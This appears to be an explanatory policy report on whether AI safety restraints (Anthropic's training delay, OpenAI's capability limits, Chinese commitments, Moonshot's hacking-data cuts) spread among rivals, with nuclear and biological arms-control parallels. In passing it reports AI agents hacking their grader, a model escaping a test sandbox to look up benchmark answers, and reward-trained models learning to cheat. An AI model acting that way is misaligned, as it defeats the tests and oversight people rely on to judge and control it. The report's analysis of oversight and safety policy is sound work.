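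Musk may sincerely believe that the whole industry should slow down, but his own company showed little sign of slowing and was trying to catch up with Anthropic. On 10 November, he said that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026).

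The public evidence from Google DeepMind and Meta shows support for oversight. Google signed the White House accord, and Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction. Meta also signed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the White House meeting that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. He stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, which is an argument for checking models rather than delaying them.

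In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) described the delays up to the end of November and named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had probably not slowed down for safety. Any of them could have postponed a training run quietly, but with Congress threatening restrictions and reporters asking who would follow, it would have had good reason to announce the delay.

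### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted the time to improve its security against theft of the model's weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to work that included alignment. Customers kept access to all its existing models.

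Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic could have started the run in November without having to explain itself.

Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required the delay either. Its remaining promise to delay development applies only when it has clear evidence that it is in the lead, which would have been hard to find because GPT-6.2 Astra was level with its best public model. Anthropic appears to have done somewhat more than it had promised during a close race, which sceptics such as Oliver Habryka would not expect.

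Anthropic also stood to gain from the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei presented it as a demonstration of the company's belief in his proposals for federal legislation, which would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Control of Congress was about to change, and a company that asks for rules is more persuasive if it has already started following them. Mowshowitz warns more generally that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders cannot see. METR's evaluators inside the company might be able to tell whether the run would have been ready in November.

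The delay was short given the pace of progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or a third of the gain Fable 5.2 had just made. Training may also finish less than six weeks late, because Anthropic could use more computing power or better methods once it begins. Moving the staff may have a larger effect than the delay if they stay in their new jobs.

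Eli Lifland welcomes the essay but objects that Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. If Lifland is right about how long alignment research will take, the direct benefit of a six-week delay is tiny, and most of its value comes from what it leads others to do.

#### The 14-day wait

When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to improve future models, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor, which then does the same more quickly. Lotz describes the wait as experimental.

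How much this slows a company down depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose the new model would let the company's researchers work 20 percent faster. If they have to keep using the old one for 14 days, they do about as much as they could have done in 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The table gives the same calculation for the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require.

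| Gain in research speed from the new model | Days lost with a 14-day wait | Days lost with a 60-day wait | Days lost with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent faster | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an advantage of the rule. It takes little from a company whose models contribute little to research, and much more when self-improvement is starting to accelerate out of control, which is when one would want to slow it down.

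Amodei favours a wait of at least 60 days when the law binds everybody, but Anthropic adopted 14 days by itself. The difference helps to show how much of the company's restraint depends on its rivals. Some of it may be caution about an untested rule, and the rest is probably due to the disadvantage of waiting when rivals don't have to.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

Later on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, could surpass human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

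OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. It proposes limits that companies would adopt together, even though the commitment sounds unconditional. It argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. It also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so it was not asking the industry to stop competing.

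Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Until the missing details are settled, no company, including OpenAI, can break the proposed rules.

#### Measuring capability by prediction

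The proposal's most specific part was a way of measuring capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

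Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. A better model might have a perplexity of 7. A limit would set how low a developer could push perplexity before it had to meet a safety requirement.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this the week before and published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5. In his version, each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Companies could adopt the limits individually, which might be easier to defend under antitrust law than a private agreement.

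A limit on perplexity applies to the resulting model, so a company can't get around it by training more efficiently, as it could with a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such efficiency gains, according to a METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A company that found a way to train the same model with half the computing could train a much better one while staying within a computing limit.

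Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that as the basis for a limit it has drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to reduce.

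One weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that, as Kaplan notes, this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. If two companies start from identical pretrained models and one spends ten times as much on reinforcement learning, its model may be far better at hacking even though both have the same pretraining loss. A company close to the limit could stop pretraining early and put the computing power into reinforcement learning. That might make matters worse, because models trained by reward can learn to cheat to get it, and OpenAI's agents had tried to hack their grader during the Hugging Face attack.

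That is a good reason to add other measurements. Kaplan's criticism also serves Anthropic's competitive interests, as almost any objection to a rival's chosen measure would. His offer to collaborate will mean more if the two companies agree on a number.

The exchange of data is stronger evidence than the exchange of views. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind," which is the plainest statement by a frontier company that it was matching something a rival had done. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent critic of the companies, who thanked OpenAI for revealing more than Anthropic had. A month earlier, Anthropic had required heavy redactions to METR's assessment.

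The race to the top therefore worked here much as Amodei describes it, except that OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed in less than two weeks. But a company can publish a curve without delaying any training, so this belongs with the less demanding kinds of restraint that had spread before.

### Which restraints rivals matched

The table covers the main steps towards slowing down, along with the publication of the loss curves.

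| Step | Company | Did it depend on others? | Had a rival matched it by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted some training after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | No | None reported before the autumn |
| Paused training after the sandbox escape | OpenAI | No | Anthropic delayed a run two months later, for different reasons |
| Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Anthropic | No | None reported |
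| 14-day wait before using a model to improve others | Anthropic | No | None reported |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Anthropic, as a proposal | Yes, on a law | No law yet |
| Limits on capability relative to people | OpenAI, as a proposal | Yes, on agreement between companies | Anthropic offered to collaborate but criticized the measure |
| Published pretraining losses | OpenAI | No | Yes, Anthropic |

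If any later adoption counts as matching, the only training delay that a rival matched was OpenAI's, and the rival was again Anthropic. Amodei did not say that he was following OpenAI's example, but he wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Anthropic's delay to improve security and alignment is roughly what that advice implies, so Anthropic may have been influenced more by OpenAI's accident than by its restraint.

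This explanation gives shared danger a larger role than the race to the top does, but it is less pessimistic than the view that companies act only on dangers in their own models. Anthropic had suffered similar, less severe incidents, so the danger was partly its own. It still delayed a run even though no recent incident had forced it to.

Nobody could reasonably have expected a rival to match Anthropic's delay in the first five days. xAI offers one of the earliest tests of whether one will. If Musk's prediction holds, Grok 5 will overtake Opus 5.5 between about 10 January and 10 February 2027, around the time Anthropic plans to resume training. If xAI postponed Grok 5, or the training run after it, for security or alignment reasons, without an accident of its own or an order from the US government, that would be the first clear case of a rival following another company into a slowdown.

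## Whether the commitments reached Chinese companies

Chinese developers are a harder test than OpenAI of whether restraint spreads, because they are less exposed to Anthropic's example and to Western regulation. They are also the closest thing in the company record to a test of whether it spreads between rival countries. Western safety policies clearly influenced what Chinese companies and officials wrote. There is less evidence that these policies changed what the companies did, and Chinese officials and advisers rejected the American calls to slow down.

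### The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments

Three Chinese developers signed the commitments. Only Zhipu AI signed at the summit in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. The organizers had wanted more Chinese signatories. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that they approached Chinese companies before the summit because the commitments would be of limited use without the world's second AI power.

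None of the three Chinese signatories had published the promised safety framework by December 2025, according to METR. Neither had Mistral AI of France, Inflection AI of the United States or the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies. Still, 12 of the 17 other signatories had a framework that METR counted. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among the eight signatories without one would be (8 × 7 × 6)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 5 percent. Joining late does not explain the difference either, since Magic and NVIDIA also joined late and did publish.

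None of the three appears to have published a framework since. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited five companies with new or fuller frameworks, none of them Chinese.

### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments organized by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do safety research, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

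Singer compared this text with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises and sometimes identical language. He concludes that there are good reasons to think the Seoul commitments directly inspired it. This is one of the clearer cases of a commitment spreading, but the British and South Korean governments had arranged the Seoul commitments. If Anthropic's example reached these companies, it did so through those governments.

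The Chinese version also omits the most demanding part, the red lines at which a company must stop, though it goes further on data security and includes a promise about open-source models. Singer suggests red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. Sceptics such as Oliver Habryka would expect this omission.

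The lack of any credit to Seoul is weak evidence against its influence. According to Singer, China often launches a domestic version of a foreign idea before joining the international one, because policies last longer there if people can trace them to Chinese roots. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

These commitments are also voluntary only in a weaker sense. China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and a think tank under the ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. An earlier pledge by the alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore be preparing for regulation, much as some Western companies were in February 2025.

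Participation has varied since. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, released the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework in 2025. AI Frontiers describes the framework as building on global practice. Their role resembled METR's in 2023, but no Chinese company was on METR's list at the end of 2025.

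Chinese officials and their advisers have moved further than the companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a framework from China's most influential AI standards body that shows growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. A third version of the framework followed in 2026. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety tests to frontier risks.

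Some of this is probably borrowed, because the people writing these documents read Western ones closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* calls Chinese scholars and policymakers "very plugged into" global AI governance. But they have set their own priorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a November 2025 CAICT report acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it medium to low, because CAICT thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

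### Missing documents and missing safeguards

A Chinese company might do a good deal of safety work without publishing a policy, because it mainly has to satisfy regulators, who can privately ask for what they want. Anthropic, by contrast, can use a public framework to attract recruits and reassure critics.

Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required developers of public chatbots and image generators to register them, and 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* says the process resembles licensing. CAICT also tests models for safety but withholds most of their names. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, nine of them as medium risk. An outsider who looked only for published frameworks would miss both the registration and the testing. The Star's *Chinese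 AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) quotes industry insiders who say that Chinese companies reduce risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens.

A published framework is a poor guide to a company's conduct. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Of these, only xAI was on METR's list of companies with a framework. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one.

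But disclosure habits explain only part of the gap. The registration tests cover content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still focused mainly on content and information security rather than catastrophic misuse, and that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance. If both are true, the companies' private files probably contain much more about politically sensitive answers than about biological weapons. CAICT also found in 2025 that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and this is hard to dismiss as Western bias because CAICT is a Chinese government institute.

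Some people at the Chinese labs told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave the labs with less computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, although a company short of chips still decides how much of its computing power to use for those tests.

Headlines from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter in autumn 2026 show signs of change, including a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhipu may have staged the release for commercial reasons, but it may also be behaving more cautiously than its missing framework suggests.

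### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data

The clearest example of a Chinese company giving up some capability for safety came in October 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

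Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. It gave each model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model on 81 percent.

The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent of the tasks. Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

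According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so Moonshot's cuts moved its own model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. That fits the company's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." The cuts protect few people for now, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

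Moonshot says its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This may matter because it ties Moonshot's releases to what other companies have already released. If Anthropic withholds a model that is unusually good at hacking, as it did with Mythos, the public frontier stays where it was, and a company following Moonshot's rule would have to hold back too. American restraint could spread to China this way even if Moonshot didn't want to imitate Anthropic. But the rule is an aim, and Moonshot uses its own test to judge whether it is meeting it. The rule also lets the hacking ability of Moonshot's models rise as fast as that of its competitors' public models.

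Moonshot had other reasons to look careful. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

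Chinese regulation is a less likely cause than the dates suggest. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding software flaws. Moonshot must have changed its training data before then, although it could have known what officials were considering. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot saw a danger in its own model while several governments were watching it. Its decision would then resemble Anthropic's safeguards without having been copied from them.

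Anthropic may have accidentally limited the hacking ability of an earlier Kimi model, K3. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, or training K3 on that model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking questions. If so, the effect wore off within months.

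### How China answered the calls to slow down

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked for an AI slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing responded mostly to the second request. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition." According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the Commerce Ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony." One researcher pointed out in the state-run *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Another complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

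The objection also applied to Americans who, unlike Amodei, did not want to slow down. A few days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

Official statements may not reflect what people in Chinese companies think. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He wrote that if he held back, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race." Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would reason this way, and Holden Karnofsky thinks few people in the industry see the race as one. But Liu was worried about his work rather than a catastrophe, and he especially did not want Anthropic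 to control the most advanced AI.

The November statements got a similar reception. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them," 2026) covered Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal for Chinese readers and included many hostile online comments. One commenter accused Anthropic of running almost to the finish line and then asking the government to close the track.

On 2 December, two days into Anthropic's delay, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Gao was rejecting a proposal, and nobody yet knows how Chinese companies would respond if their American rivals visibly slowed down for a year.

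The Chinese government had shown some concern about the risks. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them, and the two governments had opened talks on AI in May. But Chinese officials and advisers rejected slower development, especially on terms set by an American company that wanted to restrict their access to chips.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

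Amodei accepts that China may not slow down. Berkowitz quotes his argument that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would be a grave danger.

The size of the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down before Chinese companies catch up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present speed. If the American companies stop completely, the lead is gone in six months. At half speed it lasts a year, and at 80 percent of full speed it lasts two and a half years. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months if the leaders continue at a fraction *s* of their former speed. A six-week delay by every American company would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

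The size of the real lead depends on which ability is measured. On one test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. But Moonshot also said its model was at least three months behind the best closed models at hacking. A government that wanted to use up the lead would first have to decide which ability mattered.

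The calculation also assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same pace if American ones slowed down. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is common in the industry. If Chinese progress depends partly on American models, a slowdown in America would slow China too, and the lead would last longer than the formula implies.

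Amodei wants to enlarge the lead with chip controls and a crackdown on smuggling, which would give democracies more time. He also writes that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts its access to computing power. If the controls add six months to the lead but make an agreement much less likely, they allow a longer slowdown while reducing the chance of one that could outlast the lead.

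## How far evidence about companies applies to states

Most of the evidence is about American companies that hire from the same pool of researchers, sell to many of the same customers and obey the same government. The United States and China have much less in common. How much a government can learn from these companies depends on why restraint spread among them and whether the same causes operate between countries.

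The table starts with influences that may have helped restraint spread among companies, and ends with powers that only states have.

| Influence or power | Among AI companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for staff | Researchers can easily change employer | Few researchers would emigrate over a safety policy |
| Customers | Buyers can ask one company for a rival's safeguard | Other countries can choose whose AI to buy |
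| Reputation | Recruits, critics and journalists compare companies | World opinion sometimes matters, mostly when people can see the harm |
| Shared government | It can turn one company's practice into law for all | None |
| Outside evaluators | METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI | No evaluator has such access in both the United States and China |
| Danger in one's own models | Companies with similar models find similar dangers | Much the same, although a government may also see a weapon |
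| Binding promises | A company can rewrite its own policy | A state can bind all its companies by law |
| Freedom to make a deal | Antitrust law makes joint limits risky | Governments can sign treaties |
| Something to offer in return | Very little | Trade, chips and security guarantees |

### Influences that weaken at the border

Dario Amodei's recruiting argument applies least well to states. A researcher can turn down OpenAI for Anthropic without moving house. Someone who prefers another country's AI policy needs a visa to work there, may have to learn a language, and might never get clearance for sensitive work. A government can also stop important researchers from leaving, which a company cannot do.

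Countries deciding whose AI to buy are somewhat like customers of the supplying states, and a large enough group of them could insist on safeguards from both American and Chinese suppliers. They would probably ask for reliability and data protection before asking anyone to slow down, since buyers usually want better models sooner.

The lack of a shared government is a bigger problem for the comparison. A government deadline largely explains when seven of Anthropic's eleven followers published their frameworks. Nobody can impose such a deadline on both the United States and China. They can set one for themselves at a summit, but nobody can fine them for missing it. The seven companies are therefore weak evidence of what states would do, which leaves mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic to base a prediction on.

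The political pressure behind the American endorsements of September 2026 was also mostly domestic. Berkowitz wrote at the time that nobody in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment."

METR passed ideas between companies and told the public some of what happened inside them. An organization that did this in both the United States and China would be very useful, but each government would suspect it of spying for the other. Even Anthropic required a sympathetic nonprofit in its own country to make heavy redactions.

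Danger in a country's own models should carry over better as a reason for restraint, because it doesn't depend on anyone's example. If Chinese engineers find that their agents escape from test environments, they have much the same reason to stop and fix the problem as OpenAI had. But a government may draw a different conclusion from the same test result, because an intelligence agency could use a model that can break into computers, even though that ability is a liability for a company selling the model. A state might withhold such a model from the public but keep using it in secret, and its rivals would not regard that as restraint.

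If companies matched each other's safety commitments mostly because they faced the same danger, a state that wants its rivals to slow down should put more effort into showing them evidence of the danger. Setting an example might still help, but the evidence would give the rivals their own reason to slow down.

### What states can do that companies cannot

Anthropic could rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy with its board's approval, but a government has to go through a legislature to undo a law. A rival state can therefore be somewhat more confident that a legal limit will last. The law also binds every developer in the country, so a cautious company need not fear that domestic rivals will continue the work it has stopped. But it would not necessarily cover the government's own secret projects.

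Governments can also openly negotiate numbers and dates, and agree on training limits and inspections, without the antitrust risk that companies face.

A state can also offer something in return. The United States could sell China more advanced chips if China accepted a limit, or threaten to sell it fewer if it refused. Such incentives matter most for a rival that would rather race than join a general pause, since setting an example doesn't change what that rival wants. But the offer works only if Washington is willing to sell the chips, and Amodei opposes selling them.

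Despite these advantages, states have more to fear from falling behind than companies do. A company may lose its investors, but a state may worry about being attacked or coerced. It will therefore want better assurance before it slows down, and it will be more tempted to cheat.

Evidence from companies probably overstates the chance that a state would follow a rival's unprompted example of restraint, because the influences that weaken across borders are mostly those that help restraint spread without an agreement. It probably also understates the chance that two states could negotiate a joint limit, since the powers that only states have mostly help them reach and enforce agreements.

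### Three cases of one state going first

#### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the fallout frightened people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that the announcement put Washington under great political pressure. President Dwight Eisenhower understood the tactic. In 1954, he had remarked that the United States could put the Russians "on the spot" by accepting a moratorium.

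Eisenhower did not immediately follow. He and the British prime minister first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on whether anyone could detect secret tests. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. His offer was a competitor-contingent commitment, like those Anthropic made in 2026, but instruments could largely check whether its condition was met.

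All three countries, including the Soviet Union, then hurried through more tests before negotiations opened on 31 October. The moratorium that followed lasted almost three years. The negotiators disagreed about inspections, which the Americans wanted because earthquakes can look like underground explosions. The Soviet Union at first demanded an effective veto over them. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A company or country that is behind may therefore have as much to hide as one that is ahead.

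Military leaders on both sides wanted to resume testing, and relations worsened after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Khrushchev ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later. The moratorium had only delayed much of the testing. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the moratorium.

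In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. It greatly reduced fallout, but underground testing became routine and both superpowers went on developing weapons. AI companies have similarly matched each other's safeguards where outsiders can see them, while continuing to train stronger models. In both cases, the limited restraint that spread was worthwhile even though the race continued.

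The Soviet Union tried a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests again in the 1980s, and this time the United States did not join. The moratorium was close to the reversible pause that Geoffrey Irving proposes for AI companies. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet government announced on 5 February 1987 that its moratorium was over because the Americans had not stopped testing. It resumed tests three weeks later.

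#### The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced biological warfare and ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union later joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government did "essentially the opposite" of what Nixon had done. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, it decided to build a very large secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. The programme violated international law for more than 20 years. After the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to end, and in 1992 he admitted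 that it had existed.

The decision seems to have had little to do with Nixon. An older Soviet programme had been faltering, partly because senior officers thought nuclear weapons were much more important. Soviet biology was also far behind after decades of state suppression of genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the money to catch up. According to former weapons scientists, he said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not support ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

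Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov may have persuaded Soviet officials by arguing that the US Defense Department was likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens. If this argument persuaded them, Nixon's public renunciation of biological weapons had not reassured them. A state's restraint can influence a rival only if the rival believes in it, and Soviet officials had no reliable way to check whether the United States was keeping its word.

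Several AI companies also signed the Seoul commitments and never published the frameworks they had promised. But anyone could see that those frameworks were missing, whereas Western governments could not easily see what Soviet laboratories were doing. Giving up biological weapons was also easier for the United States because it kept its nuclear weapons. A country that slowed down its AI development might have nothing comparable to fall back on if its rival cheated.

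#### The reciprocal nuclear cuts of 1991

The most encouraging case began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use in battle. Eight days later, Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. In January 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin confirmed those cuts for Russia and slightly expanded them.

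Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, writes that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear cuts up to that time. By one set of estimates, the American stock fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Soviet, later Russian, stock fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590 over the same period. The two sides made these cuts without a treaty or inspections. Gorbachev did more than match Bush, adding a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a promise to eliminate 1,000 more warheads than an existing treaty required.

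Both governments had reasons to make these cuts apart from each other's example, although this looks like a race to the top. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August had made Bush afraid that the Soviets might lose control of their weapons, and the Soviet military shared that fear. American commanders already considered nuclear artillery shells expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete. Critics argue that both countries would have made the same cuts anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled these weapons as obsolete.

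Here too, the order of public announcements is misleading about who had the idea. Bush announced his cuts first, but the National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, found that he had taken up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. METR played a similar part in the origin of safety frameworks, since the first company to act publicly had not come up with the idea.

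Bush's speech probably affected the timing of Gorbachev's announcement. Gorbachev is unlikely to have announced such a similar list in early October by coincidence, and the speech had suggested specific steps for him to take. Bush offered some steps unconditionally, but he proposed eliminating land-based missiles with multiple warheads only if the Soviet Union did so too. Similarly, Anthropic adopted a short wait by itself but wants the law to require a longer one.

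The lack of inspections left room for suspicion, and even the American figures were confusing. The United States had promised to eliminate its entire stock of 850 warheads for one type of missile, but official documents later showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

Counting the Soviet moratorium of the 1980s, there are four cases, and the rival joined in two of them. In both, it had its own reason to worry, about fallout in 1958 and about stray warheads in 1991. There was less shared alarm in the two cases where the rival did not join. Rival companies also acted at around the time they found a danger for themselves. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they don't support the idea that an example is enough by itself to make a rival join.

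### Companies and governments in the Paris Call

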